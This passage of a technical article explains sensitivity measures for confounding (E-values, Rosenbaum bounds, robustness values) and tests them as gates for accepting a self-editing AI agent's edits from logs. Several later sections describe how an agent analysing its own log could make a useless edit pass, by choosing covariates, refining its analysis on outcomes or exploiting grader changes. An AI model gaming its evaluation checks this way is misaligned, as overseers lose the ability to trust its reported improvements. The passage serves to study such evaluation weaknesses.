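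For Wilson's hypothesis of no net gain, the design sensitivity is the ratio of the two success rates, 0.54/0.40 = 1.35, as long as failures are more common than successes. Small improvements are therefore very hard to establish from logs. If an edit raises success from 40% to 42%, the ratio is 1.05, so a hidden bias of 5% in the odds could explain the gain, however long the log. Wilson recommends estimating design sensitivity before a study begins, much as experimenters calculate sample size. A developer who expects a gain of two percentage points would probably do better with a randomised comparison.

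### How researchers misread Γ

Rosenbaum bounds can't show how much hidden bias there is in the data, though some researchers treat Γ as a measurement of it. *Intergenerational Support and Second-Child Fertility Intention in the Chinese Sandwich Generation*, a study of people's plans for a second child, describes the bounds as a way to "detect hidden bias". The calculation for the self-edit uses only the counts of 324 and 184, so the limit would still be 1.5 if those counts had come from a randomised experiment with no hidden bias. Researchers have to judge the actual bias from other evidence, such as how tasks reached each version.

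The limit also doesn't measure the size of the effect. Suppose another edit raises success from 1% to 1.6% in 100,000 independent pairs. Its expected counts are 1,584 wins and 984 losses, which also give a limit of about 1.5, although the gain is 0.6 percentage points instead of 14.

*confoundvis* (Hait, 2026), a paper on sensitivity-analysis software, shows why researchers should also examine the estimate itself. In data on critically ill patients, a heart catheter was associated with 6.3 extra deaths per 100 patients. Hait considered a confounder present in 40% of patients with the catheter and 20% of the others. The result would lose statistical significance if the confounder's odds ratio with death were 2.86. An odds ratio of 3.39 would reduce the estimate to two extra deaths per 100, and 6.37 would reduce it to zero. These odds ratios aren't values of Γ, but a result can also lose significance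 in an analysis using Γ while the best estimate is still large enough to matter.

Another mistake is to use the same cut-off for every study, when the limit should be compared with the confounders that are plausible in each setting. The second-child study treats a result as too sensitive if Γ is below 2, and counts its own limit of more than 2.9 as a pass. *Does internet use affect levels of depression among older adults in China* uses the same threshold but accepts its own value of 1.9 as close enough. A limit of 1.2 might be adequate if a developer assigned tasks almost at random, while a limit of 3 might be too low if users kept their hardest tasks for the version they trusted more.

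A low limit doesn't prove that there is no effect, either. *Disruptive Child Behavior and Income Inequality*, which studied the incomes of families who had received parent training, correctly describes the limit as the result of a worst-case scenario. *Causal inferences and real-world evidence*, a comparison of two prostate cancer drugs, found an average limit of only 1.14 across 26 significant effects. It advises caution but argues that the bias is small, because placebo tests and a different statistical method supported the results. The low limits don't show whether the bias is small, so that conclusion depends on how good the other checks are.

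A low limit can also result from the choice of test. *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) simulated 500 matched pairs with a real effect and no hidden bias. In the same sensitivity analysis, a standard test for numerical scores detected the effect 2% of the time, and the paper's adaptive test 87%. A developer who compares graded scores instead of successes and failures should therefore consider hidden bias when choosing a test, and choose it before seeing the results.

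### When the worst case is too pessimistic

A 1964 smoking study shows how extreme the worst case can be. It matched 36,975 heavy smokers with non-smokers. In 110 pairs only the smoker died of lung cancer, and in 12 only the non-smoker did. Lin, Fogarty and Xu (2026), in *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies*, calculate a conventional limit of 5.6. If the hidden confounder is a gene, this calculation assumes that in those 122 pairs every man who died of lung cancer carried it and his partner did not. Known genes have much weaker links with the disease. When Lin, Fogarty and Xu required each man's chance of carrying the gene to lie between 10% and 90%, the limit rose to 14.5. The higher limit is reliable only if that range is right, which the matched data can't confirm.

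For yes-or-no outcomes, Γ can limit the average bias instead of the bias in the worst pair. Hasegawa and Small (2017) proved in *Sensitivity Analysis for matched pair analysis of binary data* that the same test remains valid under this less demanding assumption. The average bias is the mean chance, across discordant pairs, that the successful task went to the candidate, converted to odds.

They applied this to a study of 699 drivers who had been in collisions. The study compared each driver's phone use in the ten minutes before the crash with their use at the same time on an earlier day. Some may not have been driving on the earlier day and may have used a landline instead. Their mobile calls could then only have fallen in the period before the crash, so the hidden bias for those drivers was unlimited.

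In a survey of 100 people who had reported crashes, about 65% had been driving at the same time the day before. If the other 35% had unlimited bias and the 65% had none, the average chance would be 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675, or odds of about 2.1. The study's limits ranged from 2.40 to 5.53, depending on which earlier day it used, so this source of bias alone couldn't explain the association.

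Even under the average interpretation, the bias in the self-edit's comparison is above the limit of 1.5. About 34.5% of the discordant pairs contain two tasks of equal difficulty and have no bias. The rest pair an easy task with a hard one, and in these the candidate wins with odds of 2.45, a chance of about 0.71. The average chance is therefore 0.345 × 0.5 + 0.655 × 0.71 = 0.638, or odds of 1.76.

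The bounds can also be too conservative when measured and unmeasured characteristics interact. The standard test applies the same Γ to every pair, but a confounder may influence treatment strongly in one group and weakly in another. Heng and Small proved that almost any such interaction makes the bounds looser than necessary for some pairs. For instance, the confounder's effect on the log odds of treatment may be λ times as strong in one group as in the other. If Γ is the limit in the strongly affected group, the limit in the other is Γ^(1/λ). With Γ = 4 and λ = 2, the weakly affected group's limit is 2.

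In Heng and Small's study of anger, the unmeasured confounder was a gene linked to aggression. Earlier research suggested that the gene affected men more strongly if they had been maltreated as children. Ignoring this interaction gave a limit of 1.31. The limit rose to 1.52 if the gene's effect was twice as strong in maltreated men, and to 2.11 if it was eight times as strong. Heng and Small had no genetic data on the men, so these figures depend on evidence from other studies.

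A self-edit could have a similar interaction if difficulty strongly affected which version handled coding tasks but mattered less for routine requests. If the effect were twice as strong for coding tasks, and coding tasks made up half the discordant pairs, the limit in the invented example would rise from 1.5 to about 1.7. When the strength of an interaction is uncertain, Heng and Small recommend reporting the limit for a range of plausible values of λ alongside the standard limit.

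## Partial R² and robustness values

E-values apply to risk ratios and Rosenbaum's Γ to matched pairs, but many analysts study logs with linear regression. It can adjust for several measured features at once and works with both graded scores and pass/fail outcomes. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) presents a sensitivity analysis for linear regression. It starts from omitted-variable bias, the error that arises when a regression leaves out a confounder.

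### Impact times imbalance

The regression that a developer would like to run is:

Y = τD + βX + γZ + error

Y is the outcome, here 1 for a solved task and 0 for a failed one. D is 1 if the candidate handled the task and 0 if the incumbent did. X stands for the measured features of the task and Z for a confounder that nobody measured. The developer wants τ, the effect of the edit with X and Z held fixed. A regression without Z gives a different coefficient, and the difference is:

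bias = γ × δ

γ is the confounder's impact, meaning how much the outcome differs between tasks one unit apart on Z, with the same version and measured features. δ is its imbalance, meaning how much the average of Z differs between the candidate's tasks and the incumbent's, after adjusting for X. If Z marks easy tasks in the invented example of the useless edit, its impact is 0.50 and its imbalance is 0.28, so the bias is 0.14, the entire gain.

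Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of people from Darfur, in Sudan. Those injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 index of support for peace. Location could explain this if people in village centres were both more likely to be injured and more inclined towards peace. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to be associated with a score about 0.39 higher to account for the whole difference. That seems a large gap for small villages whose centres resemble their outskirts.

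This calculation is easy for a yes-or-no confounder. It is harder for something like the complexity of a codebase, which has no natural unit, and harder still for several confounders acting together.

### Measuring strength by variance explained

Partial R² avoids the problem of units. It is the share of a variable's remaining variance that another variable explains once the measured features are accounted for:

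partial R² = (R² with Z − R² without Z) / (1 − R² without Z)

The analysis uses two of these shares. R²_D is the share of the remaining variance in version that the confounder explains. R²_Y is its share of the remaining variance in the outcome, with version also accounted for. Cinelli and Hazlett show that:

|bias| = standard error × √(df × R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D))

The standard error comes from the regression the developer ran, and df is that regression's degrees of freedom, the number of tasks minus the number of coefficients.

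In the invented example, difficulty explains 8.0% of the variance in version. The variance in success is 0.2442 after accounting for version. Accounting for difficulty as well reduces it to 0.1875, so difficulty explains 23.2% of the variance that version left unexplained. With a standard error of 0.0221 and 1,998 degrees of freedom, the formula again gives a bias of 0.14.

To see what fraction of an estimate a confounder could remove, the analyst needs only one number from the regression:

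f = t / √df

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error. For the self-edit, t is 6.33 and f is 0.142. Adjusting for a confounder would reduce the estimate to zero if √(R²_Y × R²_D / (1 − R²_D)) equals f and the confounder's bias has the same sign as the estimate.

More data doesn't increase f. With ten times as many tasks and the same success rates, t would rise to about 20, but f would still be 0.142. Because t grows with the amount of data, it is a poor measure of a confounder's strength. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that a t-value of 200 corresponds to a partial R² of 99.75% with 100 degrees of freedom, but less than 0.5% with 10 million.

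### The robustness value

The robustness value is the strength a confounder would need if it explained equal shares of version and outcome. Setting both shares to RV gives RV² / (1 − RV) = f², and the positive solution is:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The robustness value (RV) for the self-edit is 13.2%. To find how strong a confounder must be to make the result lose significance at the 5% level, the analyst subtracts about 1.96/√(df − 1) from f before computing the RV, which lowers it to 9.3%. With 10,000 tasks per version, this adjusted RV would be 12.0%, while the unadjusted RV would stay at 13.2%.

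A developer may want to keep an edit only if it adds at least 7 points. A confounder then needs to remove only half of the 14-point gain to bring it down to that threshold. Putting half of f into the formula gives a robustness value of 6.8%.

Unequal shares can remove the estimate too:

| Share of remaining variance in version explained | Share of remaining variance in outcome needed to remove the gain |
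|---|---|
| 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 8% | 23% |
| 13.2% | 13.2% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 2% |

Difficulty, in the third row, has a partial R² of 8% with version, well below the robustness value. It still accounts for the whole gain because its partial R² with outcome is well above that value. The robustness value rules out only confounders for which both partial R² values are below it, so a developer can't show that the edit caused the gain just by showing that a confounder is weakly related to version.

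The same thing happens in *Real Effect or Bias?* (Faries, Gao and colleagues, 2023), which simulated 1,000 patients with fibromyalgia, a chronic pain condition. In the simulated data, the choice between opioids and other drugs had no effect on pain, but a regression that left out one confounder estimated that opioids lowered pain scores by 0.30 points. The robustness value was 7.7% for reducing the estimate to zero and 1.2% for making it statistically insignificant. The missing confounder explained only 2.2% of the remaining variance in treatment but 12.2% of the remaining variance in pain. Accounting for a confounder of that strength reduced the estimate to about 0.10 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

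A confounder can explain 100% of the variation in version, as the faster server did when it arrived on the day of the edit. No regression can then separate the confounder's effect from the edit's, whatever the robustness value.

### The extreme case

Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend considering a confounder that explains all the remaining variance in the outcome. Such a confounder would reduce the estimate to zero if it also explained a share of the remaining variance in version equal to version's partial R² with the outcome, f² / (1 + f²). This share is 2.0% for the self-edit and 2.2% for the Darfur survey. A result that survives this test against plausible confounders is very robust, because the analyst doesn't have to assume anything about their link with the outcome.

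The test is usually too pessimistic for language-model agents, whose results vary from run to run. If every easy task has a 75% chance of success and every hard one a 25% chance, then 77% of the remaining variance in the invented example is luck during the run, which no confounder already present when the task arrived can explain. Confounders could explain at most the other 23%, and they would then need to explain 8% of the variation in version instead of 2%. A developer can estimate how much of the variance is luck by running the same tasks several times under the same conditions. Cinelli and Hazlett also suggest plotting less extreme cases, in which confounders explain 75% or 50% of the remaining variance.

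The bias formula also gives an upper limit on the bias from any group of confounders, including ones with non-linear effects, if the analyst uses the shares of variance that the whole group explains. As with the E-value, the threshold applies to all the missing confounders together.

### Benchmarking against measured variables

Benchmarking compares a hidden confounder with a variable in the data, because few people can judge directly whether a confounder could explain 13% of the variance. In Darfur, attackers bombed villages indiscriminately but singled out women for sexual violence, so gender was arguably the best predictor, within a village, of who was harmed. A confounder as strong as gender would explain about 1% of the remaining variance in injury and 12% of the remaining variance in attitudes. Both are below the robustness value of 13.9%. Such a confounder would reduce the estimate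 to 77% of its original size, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 32%.

Many researchers have benchmarked informally, by taking a measured variable's partial R² from the regression and assuming the hidden confounder's would be the same. Cinelli and Hazlett show with a simulation that this can mislead even when the assumption about relative strength is right. In the simulation, a measured variable X and a hidden variable Z are independent and have identical effects on treatment and outcome. The treatment has no effect, but a regression without Z estimates an effect of 0.5. X appears to explain 33% of the variance in treatment and 10% of the remaining variance in outcome. If Z explained the same shares, including it would lower the estimate only to 0.31. Z actually explains 50% and 33%, and including it lowers the estimate to zero.

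The gap has two causes. First, X, Z and random noise each contribute a third of the variance in treatment, so Z makes up half of what is left after accounting for X. Second, X and Z both raise the treatment, so among cases with the same level of treatment, a high X tends to go with a low Z. Leaving out Z therefore makes X look less important to the outcome than it is.

The formal method corrects for both. If the hidden confounder explains k times as much of the variance in version as a measured variable does, then:

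R²_D = k × R²_measured / (1 − R²_measured)

In the simulation, k is 1 and the formula gives (1/3) / (2/3) = 50%, the correct share. A similar but longer formula gives an upper limit on R²_Y.

The correction doesn't determine what k should be. Suppose another edit raises success by 10 points on both easy and hard tasks, while easy tasks again rise from 30% to 58% of the work. This time the developer has recorded which tasks are easy, and controlling for that label gives the correct gain of 10 points, with a robustness value of 10.7%. Under the formal method, a hidden confounder as strong as the label could create a false gain of up to about 17 points, which is more than the estimate. One that explained half as much of both version and outcome could create at most 8 points, so some gain would remain.

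Trust in the result therefore depends on whether anything unmeasured is as strong as task difficulty or only half as strong. The developer can't tell which from the log alone, and has to know how tasks were divided between the versions and how much of their difficulty the label misses.

Even an informed judgement about the strength of an unknown confounder can be wrong. Faries and colleagues used patients' initial pain as their benchmark because they thought an unknown confounder was unlikely to be stronger. Initial pain explained 0.9% of the variance in treatment and 12% of the variance in later pain. The confounder they had built into the data explained about as much of the variance in later pain, but more than twice as much of the variance in treatment.

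### Machine-learning estimators

*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2023) classes the robustness value among methods that depend on modelling assumptions, because it uses a linear model of the outcome. Cinelli and Hazlett would reply that a nonlinear term or interaction left out of the model can itself count as an omitted variable. Even so, a single coefficient can be a poor summary of an edit that helps with some tasks and harms others.

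Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, extended the approach to flexible models, including those that machine-learning methods estimate. They express the bias as a product of four terms:

bias = ρ × C_Y × C_D × S

The analyst can estimate the scale factor S from the data. C_Y depends on how much of the remaining variance in the outcome the missing confounder explains. C_D depends on how much the confounder would change the weights that turn outcomes into an estimated effect. For the average effect of an edit, these are the inverse probability weights described earlier. ρ is the correlation between the errors that the missing confounder causes in the outcome model and in the weights.

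A confounder can be as strong as possible and still cause no bias if ρ is zero. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which U is normally distributed around zero, the treatment is U², and U also raises the outcome. U explains all the remaining variance in both, but U and −U produce the same treatment, so their effects on the outcome cancel out. Since ρ is usually unknown, the cautious choice is to set it to 1. An analyst who can't put an upper limit on C_Y either can also set that to 1 and reason only about the confounder's link with treatment.

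This approach also requires a weaker assumption than an analysis that limits the largest change in the odds of treatment, as Rosenbaum's Γ usually does. For the effect on the tasks the candidate handled, Chernozhukov and colleagues need to limit only how much the confounder raises the average odds. A few extreme tasks can make the largest change very large while barely changing the average.

In *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026) used the same kind of bound to predict a model's performance on new tasks. They predicted GPT-4.1's score on altered versions of MATH competition problems by adjusting its results on the originals for measurable differences between the two sets. The adjusted predictions were too high, especially for problems whose underlying logic had changed. A worst-case prediction that allowed for omitted variables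 matched the true score at some assumed strength of those variables, but finding that strength required knowing the true score. A developer who adjusts an agent's score for a new task mix has the same difficulty, because text features may not capture what makes a task hard.

### From a trial to all users

A randomised trial removes confounding among the tasks in the trial, but the edit may work differently elsewhere. A developer might test an edit on customers who volunteered for early releases and then give it to everyone. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the resulting error has a familiar form:

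bias = moderation strength × moderator imbalance

A moderator is a variable that changes the size of the effect. Suppose an edit adds 10 points more on large codebases than on small ones, and large codebases make up 30% of the volunteers' tasks but 60% of everyone's. The trial then understates the average gain by 0.10 × 0.30, or 3 points.

Asiaee and colleagues also report a "robustness value", but theirs is a threshold for the product of two partial R² values. A value of 0.04 on their scale could mean a moderator that explains 20% of the remaining variance in both the effect and trial participation. On Cinelli and Hazlett's scale, it means a confounder that explains 4% of the remaining variance in both version and outcome. The newer method also requires an assumption about how much the effect varies between individual cases, which even a randomised trial can't reveal. Its partial R² form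 also assumes that the moderator acts linearly and that its imbalance is the same across all measured groups.

### Common misuses

Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a cut-off for a good robustness value. They say that 15% would offer little reassurance in a poorly controlled study, while a lower value might be enough if the researcher knew that measured variables accounted for nearly all of the selection into treatment. The invented self-edit has no effect, yet its robustness value is 13.2%, almost as high as the Darfur survey's, so a gate that accepted every edit above 10% would accept it.

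Choosing a weak benchmark also makes a result look stronger. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* gives an example in which people on low incomes were about 6 percentage points more likely to die during the study, with a robustness value of 7.6%. The tutorial describes the result as robust to a confounder three times as strong as sex. It doesn't report the same comparison for age, which was also in the data and is probably a much better predictor of death among adults aged 25 to 74. A developer could make the same mistake by benchmarking against the day of the week when the log also records the type of task.

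A more basic error is to control for something the edit has changed. Suppose an edit makes an agent call more tools without improving its success rate, and hard tasks also need more calls. Among runs with many calls, the incumbent's tasks will be mostly hard, while the candidate's will include easier ones. Controlling for the number of calls then makes the candidate look better, even if the tasks were assigned at random. The robustness value computed from that regression doesn't reveal the mistake. The tutorial notes that when researchers record a treatment and other variables together, it is often unclear which came first, so some report results with and without the doubtful control. Agent logs usually have timestamps, so a developer can restrict the controls to features recorded before the run began.

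### Several measures on the same data

Hait's paper on the confoundvis software, from October 2026, also applies several established sensitivity measures to its heart-catheter data, which cover 5,735 patients:

| Measure | What it describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness value | Share of the remaining variance in both treatment and death that a confounder must explain to remove the estimate | 0.062 |
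| E-value | Risk ratio that a confounder must have with both treatment and death to remove the estimate (or reach the confidence limit) | 1.70 (1.47) |
| Impact threshold | Product of a confounder's correlations with treatment and death that removes significance | 0.039 |
| Replacement measure | Number of patients to replace with cases showing no effect to remove significance | 3,397 |

The values 0.062 and 3,397 describe the same association in the same patients, even though one may look alarming and the other reassuring. The measures have different scales, and the first two concern the estimate while the last two concern its significance. Hait's software therefore prints each result with its own units and never ranks them. The paper's Γ of 3.87 comes from a separate study of welders, so it can't show how Γ compares with the other measures here.

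E-values and robustness values can rank two results in opposite orders. Suppose one edit cuts an agent's failure rate from 60% to 46% and another cuts it from 10% to 5%, with 1,000 tasks per version. The second edit has the higher E-value for failure (3.41 against 1.93) but the lower robustness value (9.1% against 13.2%), because halving a low failure rate is a large change as a ratio but accounts for little of the variance in outcomes.

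## Using sensitivity measures to accept or reject self-edits

A gate could use the data already in an agent's log to calculate E-values, Rosenbaum bounds and robustness values for every self-edit, then keep the edits that pass a threshold, without running either version again. But these calculations depend on assumptions about the log that a self-editing agent can easily break.

### When the grader changes with the edit

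Suppose that in the invented example, where success rose from 40% to 54%, the developer also installed a new grader on the day of the edit. The old grader marked all the incumbent's tasks and the new one marked all the candidate's. The change of grader affects the recorded scores, so it distorts the comparison as a confounder would, though it isn't strictly a confounder because it doesn't affect how well the agent works.

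As with the faster server described earlier, the grader changed exactly when the edit was made, so the bounding factor reduces to the new grader's pass rate divided by the old grader's on identical work. Ding and VanderWeele show that Cornfield's original conditions are this special case of theirs. A new grader that passes identical work 1.35 times as often is therefore enough to explain the whole gain. If the new grader were 1.5 times as lenient, a gate that compared 1.5 with the E-value of 2.04 would wrongly pass the edit.

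Rosenbaum's method gives no useful answer when each matched pair has one task from before the change and one from after, because the later task was certain to go to the candidate. No finite Γ allows for that certainty. As Γ grows, the worst-case chance that the candidate wins a discordant pair approaches 100%, and the largest possible p-value approaches 1 regardless of what is in the log.

The partial-R² formula is also undefined when the grader explains all the variation in version, because it divides by 1 − R²_D, which is then zero. The formula is more misleading when the grader explains almost all of the variation. Suppose the new grader arrived ten tasks after the edit, so that it marked 990 of the candidate's 1,000 tasks. It then explains 98% of the variation in version. To account for the whole gain, it would have to raise the pass rate by 14 points, but that effect would explain only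 0.04% of the remaining variance in success, because the grader hardly varies within either version.

The log doesn't show how lenient the new grader is, but the developer can find out by re-scoring the incumbent's stored outputs. In the earlier re-scoring case, the new grader alone raised the incumbent's score by a factor of 1.175, which leaves a risk ratio of 1.15 for the edit. If the grader raises both versions' scores by the same factor, that ratio is the edit's effect, and the developer doesn't need an E-value.

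Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* that judging more examples doesn't remove a grader's bias. Repeating an experiment doesn't help either if the evaluator has changed and every repeat uses the new version. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measures "coupling", roughly how far a self-adapting agent's preferences follow its evaluator's. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, coupling went from strong to zero in about four weeks. One batch of runs gave exactly zero in all eight repeats because the version of GPT-4o had changed, but the batch also used a different rule for updating the agent, which looked like the cause.

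### Tasks that share conditions

The confidence limit behind an E-value, the p-values behind Γ and the significance-adjusted robustness value are usually calculated as if tasks were independent. But tasks in a log often come in batches that share a version, a memory and the state of outside websites.

Strezhnev (2026), in *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment*, studied the robustness value when everyone in a group receives the same treatment. One example is a survey on whether people in counties more exposed to rising seas support climate measures more. A variable can confound a county's exposure only through differences between counties, so it can't explain why people in the same county disagree. A regression on individual answers ignores this limit.

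Strezhnev's correction amounts to dividing f² by η² (eta squared), the share of the remaining outcome variance that lies between groups. In the survey, η² was 0.32, and the correction raised the robustness value from 7.4% to 12.7%. Strezhnev notes that earlier work on Rosenbaum's method also found that results are less sensitive to hidden bias when whole groups receive the same treatment.

This correction can make an agent's weak result look stronger. Suppose the log in the invented example consists of 20 batches of 100 tasks, ten per version, and 10% of the remaining variance in success lies between batches. Analysing batches instead of tasks raises the robustness value from 13.2% to 36%, but lowers the t-value from 6.3 to 1.9 because there are now 20 observations instead of 2,000. The gain is no longer significant. A gate could therefore accept or reject the same edit depending on whether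 it analysed tasks or batches, and whether it checked the robustness value or the t-value.

The evidence is weaker if the candidate replaced the incumbent in a single switch. Anything else that changed that day is shared by all the later batches, so with respect to those changes the log contains only one observation per version.

### Selected edits and chosen covariates

Choosing the best-scoring edit from many candidates inflates all three measures. As calculated earlier, the best of 100 useless edits scores about 70% on a 40-task test, even though its true rate is 50%. Compared with an incumbent that scores 50%, it has a risk ratio of 1.4 and an E-value of 2.15, even with no confounding.

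Requiring a high E-value for the confidence limit would stop this edit, since its interval includes 1. But a useless edit has about a 2.5% chance of an interval entirely above 1, so an agent that tries 200 useless edits will produce about five such intervals. The E-value for the limit is also unreliable if the agent refined its analysis on the same outcomes, as in the study by He and colleagues.

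An agent that analyses its own log may also choose which covariates (measured background variables) to include. Suppose it adds a record of whether an unreliable outside service failed during each run. The failures are unrelated to version or difficulty, but they explain a third of the remaining variance in success. The estimated gain stays at 14 points and the confounding is unchanged, yet the robustness value rises from 13.2% to 15.9%. A gate with a threshold of 15% would now accept the edit.

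Difficulty's share of the remaining variance also rises, so an analyst who recalculated it would still see that difficulty could explain the gain. A fixed threshold doesn't account for this change. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) makes the general point that the values of some such parameters depend on which covariates researchers observe.

Covariates that a language model writes, such as a summary of how a session went, are riskier still, because they may describe something the edit changed. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026), written for clinical studies, proposes that researchers specify the causal question and assign each generated covariate a role before the main analysis. A covariate that doesn't fit a role can still suggest ideas for a later trial. A developer who uses generated covariates to accept or reject self-edits would need to specify them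 before the agent sees any results and keep the agent from changing them.

### A threshold on the size of the gain

Even without these problems, a gate that requires a minimum E-value or robustness value keeps edits with large apparent gains, whatever caused them. The E-value is only a transformation of the risk ratio, so requiring an E-value of at least 2 is the same as requiring a risk ratio of at least 1.33. Requiring a robustness value of at least 10% means requiring a gain of about 10.5 points when success rates are near 50% and both versions have equal numbers of tasks.

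The table below compares four edits or sets of edits, assuming each version has the same number of runs. The third row shows the total gain from AHE's ten rounds of edits.

| Change | Success rate before and after | E-value | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gain by a weak agent (invented) | 20% to 25% | 1.81 | 5.8% |
| Real gain by a strong agent (invented) | 80% to 85% | 1.32 | 6.4% |
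| AHE, all ten rounds | 69.7% to 77.0% | 1.44 | 7.9% |
| Useless edit with an easier task mix (invented) | 40% to 54% | 2.04 | 13.2% |

A gate that required an E-value of 2 and a robustness value of 10% would accept only the useless edit. It would also reject every edit to an agent that succeeds more than 75% of the time, because an E-value of 2 requires a risk ratio of about 1.33, which even a perfect score couldn't produce. Counting failures instead of successes would remove that limit, but a fall in failures from 4% to 3% would then pass the E-value test.

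Like the cannabis studies, two papers in other fields use a fixed cut-off. *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities* (2026) treats an E-value above 1.2 as good resistance to confounding. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how language models compare things such as the lengths of rivers, describes values above 2 as a sign of comparatively strong robustness.

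*Causal Inference of Blood Pressure Reduction and Coronary Heart Disease Risk* (2026) also uses a cut-off of 2, for the confidence limit, but makes two mistakes with its E-values. It reports an E-value of 1.96 for the estimate and 2.18 for the lower confidence limit. The second number can't be right, because the limit used for an E-value is closer to 1 than the estimate is, or on the other side of 1, so its E-value can't be the larger of the two. The paper then compares this E-value with the R² values of the measured covariates, such as 0.108 for age, and reports that it exceeds them all. Practically any result would pass that comparison, because R² can't exceed 1, which is the lowest possible E-value. An automatic gate that used the same comparison would repeat the mistake for every edit.

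The choice of measure can matter as much as the cut-off. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) calculates a "breakdown point", which is how strong omitted variables must be before they could overturn a finding. For one survey question, about cutting spending on the poor, the breakdown point is about 3% if omitted variables can affect the outcome without limit, and 54% if the analysis also limits that effect. According to the paper, whether some of its findings count as robust depends on a subjective choice of cut-off.

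### WhyLab's automatic audit

WhyLab is an attempt to build sensitivity measures into an automatic check on self-improving agents. Its anonymous developers described it in four versions of a preprint in 2026. They focused mainly on agents that change strategy in response to false feedback and then swing back and forth, which they call cognitive policy oscillation.

The audit has three components. A drift detector measures how far the distribution of evaluation results has shifted over time. A filter called C2 rejects updates whose apparent benefit is too fragile, according to both an E-value and a partial-R² measure. A damping rule limits the size of each update, using a proxy for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that should not keep growing in a stable system.

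The drift detector may pick up a change in the grader, which the filter can't. But the developer still needs to grade a fixed set of outputs to distinguish a change in the grader from a change in the agent or the tasks.

The filter's numbers mean different things depending on what counts as the treatment and the outcome, and the abstracts of the paper's four versions define neither. If the treatment is the version of the agent and the outcome is success on a task, the E-value describes a hidden difference between the tasks the two versions were given. If the treatment is a single update and the outcome is the next score, it describes hidden causes of both the update and the score. Neither reading fits false feedback well, because a wrong verdict is a measurement error, which the E-value doesn't cover.

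#### Results that shrank

The first version reported only simulations, in which C2 substantially reduced the acceptance of fragile results. This finding would be nearly circular if the filter's own thresholds defined which results were fragile.

In the second version, the full audit reduced oscillation by 76% in deliberately unstable settings. The main result for the filter came from adversarial tasks with a real language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, where C2 appeared to cut regressions (drops in the agent's performance) by 44%. The p-value was 0.014, or 0.042 after a correction that multiplied it by three.

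The third version corrected this figure. The developers compared runs with and without the filter in pairs, using all 20 random seeds, and found a 20.9% reduction with a p-value of 0.088. That is above the usual 0.05 threshold even without correcting for multiple tests. The developers had also extended the benchmark, in which agents keep track of facts under misleading conditions, to six models. Correcting for six comparisons would have raised the original p-value from 0.014 to 0.084, also above the threshold.

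Gemini 2.5 Flash had no regressions with the filter, but the developers describe that test as underpowered. On the other four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Dolphin-Llama3 8B), the filter either made no difference to regressions or increased them.

Accuracy fell on all six models, by between 0.46 and 1.09 standard deviations. If the filter had no effect on accuracy, all six would fall by chance about once in 64 trials. The size of the loss on any one model is uncertain because the study had 60 pairs of runs, 20 of them with Gemini 2.0 Flash and an average of eight with each of the others. A likely explanation for the loss is that the filter rejected useful updates along with harmful ones, as a gate that demands large gains would.

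With the same threshold, the filter rejected an average of 0.5 updates per run on one model and 13.75 on another. A difference in the models' ordinary success rates could explain part of that gap. In the table of invented edits, a five-point gain has an E-value of 1.81 for the weak agent and 1.32 for the strong one, so a threshold of 1.5 would accept the first and reject the second. The developers concluded that they had to set the threshold separately for each model.

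#### Calibration to a rejection rate

The fourth version did this for the four models outside the Gemini family. Its rule adjusts each model's minimum E-value by comparing the model's rejection rate with a target of two rejections per run. All four models lost less accuracy, and the effect on regressions improved for three of them.

The remaining benefits were modest. On GPT-4o-mini, the filter added 0.80 regressions before calibration and 0.40 after, so the agent was still better off without it by that measure. On Llama 3 8B, the increase fell from 0.30 to zero. Only Dolphin-Llama3 8B ended with fewer regressions than without the filter, moving from an increase of 0.10 to a decrease of 0.10. A filter that intervenes less should do less harm, which may explain some of these results. Less intervention doesn't explain the smaller accuracy loss on Llama 3.1 8B, where rejections rose from 0.5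 to 2.0 per run.

Calibrating the threshold this way makes the E-value lose its meaning. A threshold for confounding should depend on how strong the likely confounders are, and the number of rejections contains no information about that. An agent that makes ten bad updates in a run and one that makes none would both end up with about two rejections.

The permitted threshold range, 0.8 to 4.0, is also questionable. A standard E-value can't fall below 1, because the analyst first inverts any risk ratio below 1, as in Peña's definition. Any threshold from 0.8 up to 1 would therefore let every update through that half of the filter.

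The alternative is that WhyLab calculates something other than a standard E-value. An error in the formula could produce numbers below 1. For example, *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) prints a version that takes the absolute value of RR − 1:

E = RR + √(RR × |RR − 1|)

For risk ratios above 1, this formula gives the usual E-value. For a risk ratio of 0.3, it gives 0.76 instead of the correct 6.12 unless the analyst inverts the ratio first. WhyLab's abstracts don't show that its filter uses this formula, but the range is a reason for anyone reusing the filter to check the code.

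#### Tests on software repair

In another test, of 10,500 episodes on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the software-repair benchmark, WhyLab's audit stayed inactive throughout. Its developers had predicted this for a setting where the agent's updates are stable. The result is evidence that the audit doesn't interfere when it has nothing to correct. It can't show that the audit helps, because an audit that never intervenes gives the same results as no audit. In a follow-up on SWE-bench, a more selective version of the filter brought no net gain over the fixed one.

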